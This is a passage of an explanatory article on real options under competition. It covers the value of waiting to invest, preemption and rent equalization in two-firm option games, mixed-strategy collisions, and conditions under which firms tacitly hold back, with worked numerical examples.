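# Real options under competition: how the threat of preemption destroys the value of waiting, and what could restore it

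## Why waiting has value, and what a rival changes

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make a business investment when the owner chooses. The name comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. A company with a drilling lease or a patent can similarly invest now, later, or never. Since about 1980, economists have used the mathematics of financial options to work out what such a right is worth and when to use it. Their best-known result is that a firm should often delay a project that already looks profitable, because it learns more by waiting and cannot undo a mistaken investment.

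In most research on real options, decision makers face an uncertain environment but no rivals, as Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre noted in *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (2004). Option games add the rivals, so a firm that waits may lose the opportunity to another firm. The first of these models date from the early 1990s, according to Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues in *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (2010). How much of the value of waiting remains under this threat matters to property developers, drug companies and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of their day. Each of these AI companies might like to go slower but fear being the only one that does.

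### What a firm gives up by investing

An investment is irreversible when the firm cannot recover the money if it changes its mind, which makes the money a sunk cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the plant loses its value, and another steel company would pay little for it. Even office equipment and trucks, which almost any business could use, resell for well below their price when new.

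Business schools teach a rule for deciding whether to invest. The firm adds up the cash it expects from the project, reducing later sums because money in hand today could earn interest, and subtracts the cost. The result is the net present value, or NPV, and the rule is to invest if it is not negative. Pindyck argues that this rule is wrong whenever the investment is irreversible and the firm could also make it later.

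His example uses only two dates. A widget factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an NPV of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the NPV is $386.

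Where does the extra $86 come from? The firm that waits loses this year's $100 of revenue. It saves about $73 because it pays the $800 a year later. And it escapes the bad outcome, in which it would own a factory worth less than it cost; that escape is worth about $114 in today's money. The sum is $86, and this is the option value of waiting: what a decision-maker gains by being free to postpone an irreversible step until more is known. (Pindyck also speaks of the whole $386 as the value of the option to invest. The two figures coincide when investing today would earn exactly nothing, a case that comes up below.)

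A firm that builds today pays $800 in cash and gives up an opportunity worth $386. Its full cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 it gets.

The firm in the example cares only about expected value, so the result doesn't depend on managers being risk-averse. Pindyck shows that the firm would still do better to wait if it could hedge the widget price in a futures market. But the result does require that the firm can choose when to build. If it had to build today or never, it should build today, and the ordinary NPV rule would be right. The firm should also build today if the factory costs less than $642, because the year of revenue lost by waiting would then outweigh the protection that waiting provides.

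### The lone firm's rule

Prices keep changing after the first year. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) replaced the single coin toss with a value that changes continually, and its solution is the benchmark for later models of competition. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) made it the standard textbook treatment.

Let X stand for the state of demand, which multiplies the firm's profit. It moves as a random walk in percentage terms:

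dX = μX dt + σX dB

Here μ is the expected growth rate and dB is a random shock, as likely to push X up as down. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of X's yearly percentage changes, so it measures how much X typically varies in a year. The firm sees X today but cannot predict whether it will rise or fall next.

If the project earns X a year forever, it is worth V = X/(r − μ), where r is the interest rate and μ is the growth rate of X. The growth rate has to be below the interest rate; otherwise the firm would gain by waiting however high demand went, and would never invest. Discounting at r assumes that investors are indifferent to risk. McDonald and Siegel give a version for risk-averse investors, which has the same form with adjusted rates.

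The firm's problem is to pick an investment threshold, the level of demand or project value at which it stops waiting and invests. A higher threshold means a bigger gain on the day, but the day comes later and may not come at all. Call the threshold V* and the cost I. One unit of money that the firm will receive when the project's value first climbs from V to V* is worth (V/V*)^β today, where β is the root above 1 of this quadratic equation:

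½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

So the plan to invest at V* is worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β. Choosing V* to make this as large as possible gives the rule:

V* = β/(β − 1) × I

Since β is above 1, the multiple β/(β − 1) is also above 1, so the firm invests only when the project's value exceeds its cost by the margin this multiple sets. A lower β increases both the margin and the value of waiting.

For a project that costs 100, with an interest rate of 4%, no expected growth and volatility of 20%, the quadratic reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2. The project is worth X/0.04, or 25X, and breaks even at X = 4. The lone firm should wait until X = 8, when the project is worth 200, twice its cost.

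Pindyck uses the same rates and volatility as his base case, and calls volatility of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects. McDonald and Siegel note that 20% is about the volatility of the stock market. Their rule of thumb for this case, with no growth and σ² equal to the interest rate, is that the firm should invest when the project is worth twice its cost.

### Why investing at 4 would be a mistake

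Suppose X is 4 today. The firm can commit to any threshold, and the formula gives the value of each plan.

| Firm invests when X reaches | Project value then | Gain then | Worth today of 1 received then | Worth today of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (at once) | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 0.64 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 250 | 150 | 0.16 | 24.0 |
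| 12 | 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |

A firm that invests at 4 pays 100 for something worth 100 and gives up an opportunity worth 25. McDonald and Siegel report the same figure, 25 cents per dollar of cost, for a break-even project under their rule of thumb.

At X = 4, waiting is free, because the firm forgoes profit of 4 a year but earns interest of 4 a year on the 100 it has not spent. Waiting also protects the firm if demand falls. If demand halves, the firm that invested owns a project worth 50 for which it paid 100, while the firm that waited still has its money. If demand doubles, both gain 100. As X rises above 4, waiting begins to cost money. Bernanke (1980) stated the general principle in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting. At X = 8, the firm forgoes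 8 a year and earns 4 in interest, a net cost of 4 a year, which is exactly what the protection is still worth to it.

The table shows that a firm loses little by investing slightly too early. Moving at 6 instead of 8 gives up less than 3 of its 25, while moving at 4 gives up all of it. So a rival that hurries a firm a little does modest damage, and the loss becomes large only when the firm is hurried most of the way to break-even.

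The waiting rule is right on average, but it can look foolish in hindsight. With no growth in demand, a firm that starts at X = 4 has only an even chance of ever seeing X = 8. McDonald and Siegel mention only in a footnote that demand may never get there. Sometimes demand will climb to 7, fall back and never return, and the firm will have passed up a project that, at the time, was expected to make money.

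The investment threshold depends mostly on volatility. When volatility is 10% instead of 20%, the lone firm invests at about X = 5.7; at 30%, it waits until X reaches about 11. Pindyck sees this effect in oil companies in the mid-1980s, when prices fell but became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, and spent less on developing them. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes more broadly that firms wait to invest until price is substantially above long-run average cost.

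The effect of interest rates depends on what is held fixed. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth rate fixed and find that a higher interest rate lowers the required margin over cost. Pindyck finds that it raises the margin, because he holds fixed the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so growth rises along with the interest rate.

### An opportunity that belongs to one firm

Everything so far assumes that the opportunity will still be there when the firm wants it. McDonald and Siegel's leading case is a "franchise monopolist", protected from competition by a patent or trade secret. Pindyck concedes that firms cannot always delay, for example when they expect a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm.

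The single-firm model can be adapted to allow for this. McDonald and Siegel let the project's value drop to zero at a random moment, for instance because another innovator launches a better product, and show that the solution keeps its form. The firm just adds the yearly chance of the drop to the interest rate. For the project that costs 100, suppose that each year of waiting carries an 8% chance that a rival takes the whole opportunity, while a firm that has already invested is safe. The firm now solves the quadratic with 12% in place of 4%. The root rises from 2 to 3, and the firm invests earlier, at a threshold of X = 6 instead of X = 8. The opportunity at X = 4 is worth about 15 instead of 25, so competition has destroyed two fifths of its value but left a good deal.

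Using a fixed 8% assumes that the rival's entry does not depend on demand or on the first firm's plans. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues object that early models of this kind do not explain what drives competitors to enter. A rival considering the same project watches the same X. It will not invest when demand is hopeless, and if it knows that the first firm means to invest when X reaches 6, it has a reason to invest slightly earlier. The chance of losing the opportunity therefore depends on both firms' plans and cannot be calculated from one firm's decision alone.

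### Leaders, followers and equilibrium

When two firms can each make the investment, the first to invest is the leader and the other is the follower. A first-mover advantage exists when leading is worth more than following, typically because the leader has the market to itself until the follower invests. When demand, X, is very low, leading is worth less than following because the leader has sunk its money too soon. The preemption point is the lowest X at which leading is worth as much as following.

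Economists use equilibrium to predict what such firms will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is therefore stable, but it need not be good for the players. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, gives the example of trade wars, in which players who each act rationally arrive at a result that is irrational for all of them together.

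Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a firm would not carry out. Suppose one firm threatens that if its rival invests at X = 5, it will invest the next day and ruin the market for both. If the rival believes this and stays out, neither firm has a reason to change its plan. But once the rival had invested, carrying out the threat would mean paying 100 for half of a poor market, so the first firm would not do it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including those it never does reach.

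Most studies of option games use a Markov-perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the current state, meaning the facts that still affect payoffs. Here the state is the level of X and which firms have already invested. A typical strategy would be "invest once X reaches 6 if the rival has not, and otherwise wait for 12". Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defend the restriction because it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, ignores past events that no longer affect payoffs, and often reduces a large number of possible equilibria to a few. But a firm that follows such a strategy cannot punish a rival for breaking an earlier promise unless the breach changed somebody's profits, so the restriction rules out by assumption one way competitors might hold each other to a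 bargain.

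## How the threat of preemption brings investment forward

Economists solve the two-firm game backwards. They work out what the second firm will do once the first has invested, use that to value the first firm's position, and then ask how early the firms will invest to get it.

The approach comes from research on new technology. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models firms choosing when to adopt a cost-cutting innovation. A firm that adopts before its rival profits at the rival's expense, but waiting may make adoption cheaper. In this model, firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) lets each firm react to the other's actions, and finds a race in which being first ends up worth no more than being second.

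Neither game included uncertainty. Frank Smets added it in a 1991 working paper about two international competitors, and Dixit and Pindyck's textbook presents a simpler version in which a firm earns nothing until it invests. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (Huisman and Kort, 1999) then extended Fudenberg and Tirole's results more fully to uncertain demand.

Suppose two identical firms can each invest in the earlier project, which costs 100 and has β = 2, and in which a lone owner would invest at X = 8. A firm's yearly profit per unit of X is y10 = 1 when only that firm has invested, y11 = 0.5 when both have, y01 = 0 when only its rival has, and y00 = 0 when neither has. One plant therefore earns X a year and two plants earn X/2 each, so the second plant adds nothing to the industry's revenue.

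### The follower waits until 16

Once the leader has invested, the follower has nobody left to fear, because the leader has already made its only move. The follower faces the lone firm's problem with half the revenue. Its project is worth 12.5X, the rule still requires a value of 200, and so it waits until X = 16. In general, when a firm earns nothing before it invests, the follower's threshold X₂ is

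X₂ = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)I / y11

On the day it invests, the follower gains 100. While demand is below 16, its position is therefore worth

F(X) = 100 × (X/16)² = 0.390625X²

This formula does not include the date of the leader's investment. The follower is equally well off whether the leader invests at X = 5 or waits until X = 8, because in both cases the follower earns nothing until demand reaches 16.

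### What leading is worth

If the leader kept the market forever, its investment would be worth 25X − 100. But when X first reaches 16, the follower arrives and the leader's revenue halves. The lost half is worth 200 on that day, or 200 × (X/16)² today. Subtracting it gives

L(X) = 25X − 100 − 0.78125X²

| Demand X | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
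| 5.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 12 | 87.5 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The two values are equal when 25X − 100 = 1.171875X², which has solutions X = 16/3 (about 5.33) and X = 16. The lower solution is the preemption point. At X = 16 the follower would enter immediately, so the leader would have no time alone in the market.

### Why neither firm can hold out for 8

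A leader facing no threat of preemption would invest at X = 8, as a lone owner would. The follower's entry at X = 16 costs the leader money, but the loss is the same whether the leader invests at 6 or at 8, so it doesn't affect when the leader should invest.

Suppose firm A plans to invest at X = 8. For firm B, leading at 7.9 is worth about 49 and following is worth about 24, so B plans to invest at 7.9. A's best response is to invest slightly earlier still. Dias and Teixeira (2003) describe this undercutting step by step in *Continuous-Time Option Games*. The undercutting ends when a firm has nothing more to gain by investing before its rival, which in this example happens at X = 5.33.

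The undercutting would not start if the firms had committed to their dates, as they do in Reinganum's model. If A is committed to building when demand reaches 8 and B builds at 7.9, B has the market to itself only until demand reaches 8. After that it shares the market, and its investment is worth close to zero. B would do better to follow and get 24. In Fudenberg and Tirole's version, A can change its mind, and once it sees that B has built, it will want to wait until demand reaches 16. B knows this, so it can ignore A's announcement. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, attributes the race to the combination of two conditions: the leader cannot undo its investment, and the follower will not carry out a plan that has become bad for it.

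One firm therefore invests at 5.33 and the other at 16, and both positions are worth 11.1 when the first firm invests. Competition to be first drives the leader's payoff down to the follower's, a result called rent equalization. Fudenberg and Tirole proved it for two firms and found that it does not extend to oligopolies in general.

Preemption still leaves the leader some value, which Huisman and Kort call the "strategic option value of waiting". They show that in a preemption equilibrium this value is lower than a monopolist's option value. In the example, an exclusive right to the project would be worth 44.4 at X = 5.33, four times what either competitor has.

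### Where half the value goes

The two firms' joint value falls from 44.4 to 22.2. This loss, called rent dissipation, occurs when firms invest too early or twice in order to be first. In this example, early investment and duplicate investment each account for half of the loss.

A single owner would wait until demand, X, reaches 8. Building at 5.33 yields a plant worth 133.3 for 100, a gain of 33.3 instead of the 44.4 from waiting, so building early loses 11.1. The other 11.1 of the loss is the cost of the second plant. The follower will spend 100 if demand reaches 16, and the present value of that spending is 11.1. The second plant adds no revenue overall because it only takes revenue the leader was already collecting.

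Suppose that a regulator gives A the right to go first and lets B in only afterwards. A then invests when X reaches 8. At X = 5.33, A's position is worth 22.2 and B's is still 11.1, for a total of 33.3. The threat of preemption therefore halves the value of A's position without benefiting B, because investing earlier uses up the whole advantage of going first.

If demand starts at X = 4, competition raises the probability that any firm ever builds from 1/2 to 3/4. After the leader invests, there is a 2/3 probability that demand never reaches 16 and the leader keeps the market to itself, though demand in that case is usually weak.

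These losses fall on the firms, but customers may gain from earlier investment. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty: Merging Real Options with Game Theory*, study a related model in which the investment brings a new generation of products. When the investment is cheap, customers gain more from getting the product early than the firms lose by racing, but when it is expensive and the first mover's advantage is small, society does better if the firms wait.

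### From erosion to elimination

How much of the value of waiting survives depends mainly on what the follower can expect to earn. In the table, the only part of the example that changes is y11, each firm's profit once both have invested.

| Profit when both have invested (y11) | First firm invests at | Second firm invests at | One firm's value, as a share of an exclusive right |
|---|---|---|---|
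| 0.75 | 6.40 | 10.7 | 56% |
| 0.50 | 5.33 | 16 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 4.57 | 32 | 6% |
| 0 | 4.00 | never | 0% |

In the last row, the first firm to invest takes the whole market. The follower would pay 100 for a plant that earns nothing, so it never invests and its position is worth zero. Leading is worth 25X − 100, so each firm prefers to lead as soon as that value is positive. Competition to invest first therefore lowers the investment threshold to the break-even point, X = 4, where the leader gains nothing from an opportunity that would have been worth 25 to a single owner. The firms end up following the ordinary NPV rule exactly, though that rule would be wrong for a firm that could safely wait.

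If two firms sell the same product and compete on price, they can undercut each other until price equals running cost, and neither recovers any of its investment. Riordan and Salant (1994) study such firms when better technologies keep arriving and each adoption costs a lump sum. They find that one firm makes all the adoptions, and that the threat of preemption by the other makes it adopt so early that its discounted profits are zero. This result need not hold when firms compete by choosing quantities, because both then earn some profit.

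Competition can also eliminate the value of waiting when firms are not competing for a single prize. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, considers two firms that can add capacity in steps as small as they like. If both simply expand whenever the market price rises above a fixed level, they fall into what Steg calls a "preemption trap", where every investment has a net present value of zero. They can keep some of the option value if each makes its expansion depend on the other's capacity. Each firm then has a reason not to add capacity, because its rival would respond by adding more.

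Higher volatility, by contrast, weakens the pressure to invest early. When demand is more uncertain, the follower's freedom to wait is worth more, so a firm will sacrifice less to avoid being the follower. In the example, each firm's share of the value of an exclusive right is y11 raised to the power β. With y11 = 0.5 and volatility of 30%, β falls to about 1.6 and each firm keeps 34% instead of 25%. The first investment comes at about X = 7, compared with 11 for a lone firm. With volatility of 10%, each firm keeps only about 10%, and the first investment comes at about 4.3, barely above break-even.

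### An opportunity that makes both firms poorer

So far neither firm had any existing profits to lose. Now suppose that both are already in business and earn 0.2X a year each (y00 = 0.2), and that the first to adopt a new technology will take all of the other's sales until the other adopts too (y01 = 0, as before). The values of leading and following do not change, because y00 matters only while neither firm has adopted, so the preemption point is still 5.33.

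At that point, a firm's existing business would be worth 26.7 if it could go on undisturbed, but the firm gives it up for a leading position worth 11.1. Measured against the status quo, the investment has a net present value of −15.6. The firm is still right to invest, because if it holds back, its rival will adopt and the status quo will end anyway. A lone firm with the same profits would have waited until X = 10.

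Huisman and Kort found that preemption can make it optimal to invest even when the net present value is negative. If demand is at 4 when the technology appears, its arrival lowers each firm's value from 20 to 11.25. When the firms' existing profit is larger, they may both hold back without a contract, but at a profit of 0.2X each has too strong an incentive to invest first.

### When both want to go first

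If demand starts low and moves without jumps, it passes through 5.33 on the way up, where leading and following are worth the same to each firm. But a market can open when demand is already high, for example because a government lifts a ban. Suppose it opens at X = 8, with y00 back at zero. Leading is then worth 50 and following 25. If both firms build, each pays 100 for a half share worth 100 and gains nothing.

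If both firms plan to invest, either would do better to wait and collect 25. If both plan to wait, either would do better to invest and collect 50. There are two equilibria in which one firm invests and the other waits, but because the firms are identical, nothing in their situation determines which one invests.

Smets, then Dixit and Pindyck, and many later authors assumed that if both firms try to invest at the same moment, only one succeeds, with a probability of one half each. Huisman, Kort and colleagues object that the game as described includes nobody to make this random choice. The assumption also raises the firms' expected payoffs. If the firms cannot both invest at once, trying to invest carries no risk, so both always try, and each expects (50 + 25)/2 = 37.5. Without the assumption, each can expect only 25, as the calculation below shows.

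Huisman, Kort and colleagues think the firms could not agree through talks on who invests first. Neither would volunteer to be the follower, whose role is worth 25. The leader could promise to compensate the follower, but such a deal is illegal, and the leader would have no reason to pay once it had its plant. If some mechanism made the promise binding, the firms would have no need to race, and the leader would invest at its best date. This argument seems right about side payments but a little too strong in ruling out a coin toss. The firms lack a coin toss that both trust, but if they both saw the same result and believed that the winner was investing at that instant, the loser would stand aside without being paid, because it would prefer 25 to the zero it would get if both invested at once.

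Circumstances sometimes determine which firm moves first. Huisman, Kort and colleagues cite other researchers who justify this with the example of two computer makers planning announcements at the same trade fair. If one press conference happens to come first, the second firm can hear it and postpone its own product. If the fair schedules both conferences for the same hour, neither firm can hear the other's announcement before making its own.

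The alternative is a mixed strategy, in which a firm invests with some probability. The firms play imaginary rounds that take no time. In each round, each firm invests with probability α, and if neither does, they play again. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, compare this to two people who may each grab a dollar from a table, when both pay a penalty if they grab together.

To find α, consider a firm whose rival invests with probability α in each round. If the firm never invests, the rival sooner or later will, and the firm gets F. If it invests now, it gets L with probability 1 − α and the collision payoff, M, with probability α. Were one of these better, the firm would not randomise. The two must therefore be equal, which gives

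α = (L − F)/(L − M)

At X = 8, each firm invests in a given round with probability α = (50 − 25)/(50 − 0) = 0.5. Both firms therefore invest with probability 1/4, exactly one invests with probability 1/2, and neither invests with probability 1/4, in which case they play again. When the rounds are over, A leads, B leads, or both have invested by mistake, each with probability 1/3. In general, the probability of a mistake is α/(2 − α). Each firm's expected payoff is (50 + 25 + 0)/3 = 25, which is the follower's value.

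Rent equalization holds here too, although no one can invest early any more to bring it about. Instead, collisions, in which both firms invest at once, equalize the rents by costing the pair an expected 25, exactly the gap between the leader's and the follower's payoffs. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, call simultaneous investment "the price of preemption".

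| Demand when the market opens | Payoff to each if both invest | Chance of investing, per round | Chance of a mistake | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 | −33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 6 | −25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 39.1 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 56.3 |
| 14 | 75 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76.6 |

Just above the preemption point, investing at the same time would leave both firms with large losses, so each is cautious and such mistakes are rare. Near 16, both invest at once almost every time, but this does little harm because the follower was about to invest anyway. Huisman, Kort and colleagues give an example with less volatile demand and a less damaging rival, in which each firm invests with probability 0.45 per round and the chance of a mistake is 28%.

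Firms do worse in the winner-takes-all case. At X = 8, a firm that invests alone gains 100, a firm that stays out while its rival invests gets nothing, and two firms that invest at the same time lose 100 each. The probabilities are the same as before, and each firm's expected payoff is zero, even though the plant would be worth twice its cost to a single owner.

Managers don't have to decide at random whether to build a factory. Huisman, Kort and colleagues point to Harsanyi's result that if each firm has some small reason, hidden from its rival, to like or dislike leading, then each makes a definite decision that looks random to the other. The probability α then measures how unsure each firm is about its rival. On this reading, a collision happens because each firm had good reason to think that the other might hold back.

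### Making rounds that take no time respectable

Economists took some time to justify rounds without duration, because continuous time has no next moment. In a game with weekly moves, a firm can invest this week with probability one half and try again next week. As the weeks shrink towards zero, all of those attempts fall at a single instant. An ordinary probability distribution over dates can record that the firms invest at that instant, but not how likely they were to invest in the same round. Fudenberg and Tirole kept this information by adding a second number to each strategy, the α above, and interpreting it as the limit of the probabilities in games with ever shorter periods.

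Their construction suited models in which only time changes. Steg points out that authors often applied its arguments to random demand without completing them, since demand, unlike time, can rise towards a threshold and then fall back. Thijssen (2006), in *Non-Exclusive Real Options and the Principle of Rent-Equalisation*, rebuilt the construction to track both real time and the rounds played while real time stands still. Thijssen then proved that an equilibrium exists and that rents equalize for a much wider class of random processes than the one used here. In one application, the two firms' profits depend on different shocks, for example because one firm is foreign and bears exchange-rate risk. The firms are then generally not equally likely to lead, so choosing the leader with a fair coin would give the wrong answer.

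Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2012), in *Symmetric equilibrium strategies in game theoretic real option models*, used the method to correct the common claim that two firms will never invest together when only one of them should. In many cases, the probability that both invest is above zero. The claim does hold when demand rises smoothly to the preemption point from below, because α is zero there and each firm has a 50% chance of investing first.

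Riedel and Steg found a further gap in the familiar account, in which one firm invests at the preemption point and the other at its follower threshold. As plans made in advance, these do not form an equilibrium. If B simply plans to wait for 16, A has no reason to hurry and should wait for 8. A will invest at 5.33 only if B would otherwise invest immediately, and several well-known papers do not include this threat. B waits for 16 only after A has invested first, so that wait cannot be B's initial plan. In Riedel and Steg's plans, both firms are ready to invest immediately at every level of demand between 5.33 and 16, with the probabilities in the table. They prove that these plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also drop a restriction in the approach of Thijssen, Huisman and Kort that tied the two firms' strategies to each other, so each firm now chooses freely from its own set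 of strategies.

*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) shows a limit on what firms can gain by randomising differently in games where a collision is always the worst outcome. If an equilibrium gives both firms the same payoff, that payoff cannot exceed the value of a right to collect, at the best possible moment, the lower of the leader's and the follower's values. In the example, that right is worth exactly as much as following, so two firms in the same position can do no better than the race unless their payoffs differ.

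*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) criticises many timing models for relying on complete plans and improvised versions of Nash equilibrium, which make it hard to see how players act and react over time. It offers a more general model of timing games and recovers the symmetric equilibrium of the dollar game within it. This dispute over foundations does not affect the numbers in the example.

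They do depend on demand moving without jumps. Riedel and Steg give an example of two firms that can each switch to a new product. Firm 1 already has a good technology for it, which keeps improving, and firm 2 may catch up at any moment. Until then, only firm 1 is certain to gain by leading, and both firms can expect leading to be worth more later, so by the usual reasoning both would wait until firm 2 catches up. Yet in every equilibrium of this game, one of the firms invests before then, when the two are not yet rivals for the lead. The catch-up would start a race at once, and neither firm can expect more than the follower's value in a race, so firm 1 would lose its advantage before it could use it.

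## When both firms hold back without a contract

In the earlier example, two firms that each earn 0.2X a year from an old technology will race to adopt the new one. If each earns 0.25X instead, a second outcome becomes possible, in which neither adopts until demand reaches 32. At X = 4, each firm is worth 26.6 if both wait and 12.5 if they race.

In a joint-waiting equilibrium, both firms hold back even without a contract because neither gains by moving first. Economists also call this tacit collusion, although the firms need not communicate.

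### When moving first does not pay

Whether a firm gains by breaking ranks depends on four differences in yearly profit per unit of X.

| Symbol | Difference | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | y10 − y00 | what a firm gains by investing alone |
| b | y11 − y00 | what each firm gains if both invest |
| c | y11 − y01 | what the follower gains by catching up |
| e | y10 − y11 | what the leader loses when the follower catches up |

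The lone firm's rule applies to each of the first three. A firm that can pay I to raise its profit by g per unit of X should invest when X reaches β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)I/g, and its net gain then is I/(β − 1). Replacing g with a, b and c gives the best thresholds for investing first (X₁), investing together (Xⱼ) and investing as the follower (X₂).

Waiting for Xⱼ adds I/(β − 1) × (X/Xⱼ)^β to the value of a firm's existing business. Breaking ranks at X₁ adds I/(β − 1) × (X/X₁)^β, minus what the leader will lose when the follower arrives, which is worth eX₂/(r − μ) × (X/X₂)^β today. Each threshold is inversely proportional to its gain, so most of the terms cancel. Joint waiting survives if and only if

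a^β ≤ b^β + βe·c^(β−1)

The cost of investing no longer appears. Steg proves a more general version for firms with unequal costs and shows that one comparison is enough, because a firm that doesn't want to lead at X₁ doesn't want to lead at any other level of demand below the follower's threshold. If b is zero or negative, the firms gain nothing by both investing, so they wait forever and the term b^β disappears.

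When β = 2, the condition reduces to e ≤ 2(y00 − y01), so the leader's temporary advantage must be no more than twice what a firm loses when its rival moves first. The condition is easier to meet when y00 is high, because the leader gives up a good business to get the new one, and when y01 is low, because a follower that has lost a lot of profit catches up sooner and shortens the lead. The follower's threat to catch up is credible because doing so is its best move once the leader has moved.

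In a new market, neither firm has any profit to lose, so y00 = y01 and, for every β, the condition fails whenever a lone leader earns more than it would after the follower arrives. With b = c and a = b + e, the right-hand side is the tangent to the curve a^β at a = b, and the curve lies above the tangent everywhere else. Steg also gives an economic reason. If a rival's investment doesn't reduce a firm's current profit, becoming the follower later is never worth more than becoming the follower now, so a firm that prefers leading to following has no reason to wait.

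### Why young industries race and mature ones may not

Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux (2007), in *The Dynamics of Industry Investments*, model two firms that build an industry one plant at a time. Each plant is large relative to the market, and the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. As long as either firm has no plant, preemption is the only equilibrium. Once both have plants, they may be able to jointly postpone the next round of building, because a new plant would lower the price they get for output from their existing ones.

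An industry can therefore be most competitive when only one firm is active, and become less competitive when the second arrives. Boyer and colleagues suggest that simultaneous investment by established firms of similar size may be a sign of market power. Tacit collusion is also awkward for regulators because, in this model, the firms compete normally over output and hold back only on investment.

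### How uncertainty can end a race

In *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*, Huisman and Kort distinguish three scenarios. In one, the firms race to invest first. In another, they invest jointly, and the option value of waiting is the same as a monopolist's. In the third, they race when uncertainty is low, but when it is high, joint investment becomes an equilibrium that both prefer.

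All three can arise from small changes in one example. Let each firm earn y00 = 1 before anyone invests, y01 = 0.6 if only its rival has invested, and y11 = 1.3 once both have. The cost is still 100, the interest rate 4% and expected growth zero. If a lone leader's earnings, y10, are at most 1.7, the firms can wait together at any volatility. If y10 is more than about 2.2, they always race. Between those values, whether they can wait together depends on volatility, as it does for y10 = 2.15.

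| | Volatility 20% | Volatility 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Option root β | 2 | 1.30 |
| Preemption point | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Best moment to break ranks | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Follower's threshold | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Joint investment threshold | 26.7 | 57.3 |
| Value of breaking ranks at the best moment | 183.9 | 430.3 |
| Value of continuing to wait at that moment | 180.7 | 431.1 |

At 20% volatility, a firm gains 3.2 by investing before its rival, less than 2% of its value. That is enough to make the firms undercut each other, which brings the first investment forward to 3.3. At that point each firm is worth 58.5, compared with 84.9 if both had waited. Joint waiting becomes sustainable at a volatility of about 36%, and at 45% a firm no longer gains by investing first.

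Higher volatility favours waiting because it raises the present value of distant rewards, and the rewards of waiting lie further off than those of breaking ranks. At the best moment to break ranks, a payoff of 1 received at the joint threshold is worth 0.07 at 20% volatility and 0.17 at 45%. Higher volatility also makes demand more likely to climb high enough to bring the follower in, which increases the present value of the leader's eventual loss. Boyer and colleagues find that faster growth and lower interest rates also favour waiting, because each lowers β.

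However, uncertainty doesn't always make the first firm wait longer. In *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, Mason and Weeds (2009) study new markets in which being first may bring a lasting advantage. A lone firm's investment threshold rises without limit as volatility grows, but in a race the leader's threshold has a ceiling if the leader keeps an advantage after the follower arrives. For example, if the leader then keeps 75% of a lone investor's profit and the follower earns 50%, the leader's threshold never exceeds four times the break-even level, however uncertain the market.

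More uncertainty can even make the leader invest sooner. This happens in one of their examples where the follower's arrival raises the leader's profit by a fifth, perhaps because a second supplier attracts more customers to the product. Higher volatility then makes leading more attractive too, since demand is more likely to reach the level at which the follower invests. But the leader's threshold falls by less than 1%, and it rises again once volatility is high enough.

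Mason and Weeds also find joint waiting in new markets, which the condition above rules out. They allow two firms that invest together to earn more than two that invest in sequence, as might happen when companies launch products to a common standard. In their example, each firm earns 80% of a lone investor's profit if they invest together. If they invest in sequence, the leader ends up with 75% and the follower with 60%. With these profits, joint waiting becomes possible at a volatility of about 34%. If the lasting advantage of being first is larger than the benefit of investing together, joint waiting is impossible even under extreme uncertainty.

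### Waiting for fear of starting a patent race

Two firms that earn nothing yet may also hold back if one firm's investment puts the other's opportunity at risk. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms that can each start research towards the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates. A firm doing research has a fixed chance of success each year, and the first to succeed gets the patent, leaving the other with nothing.

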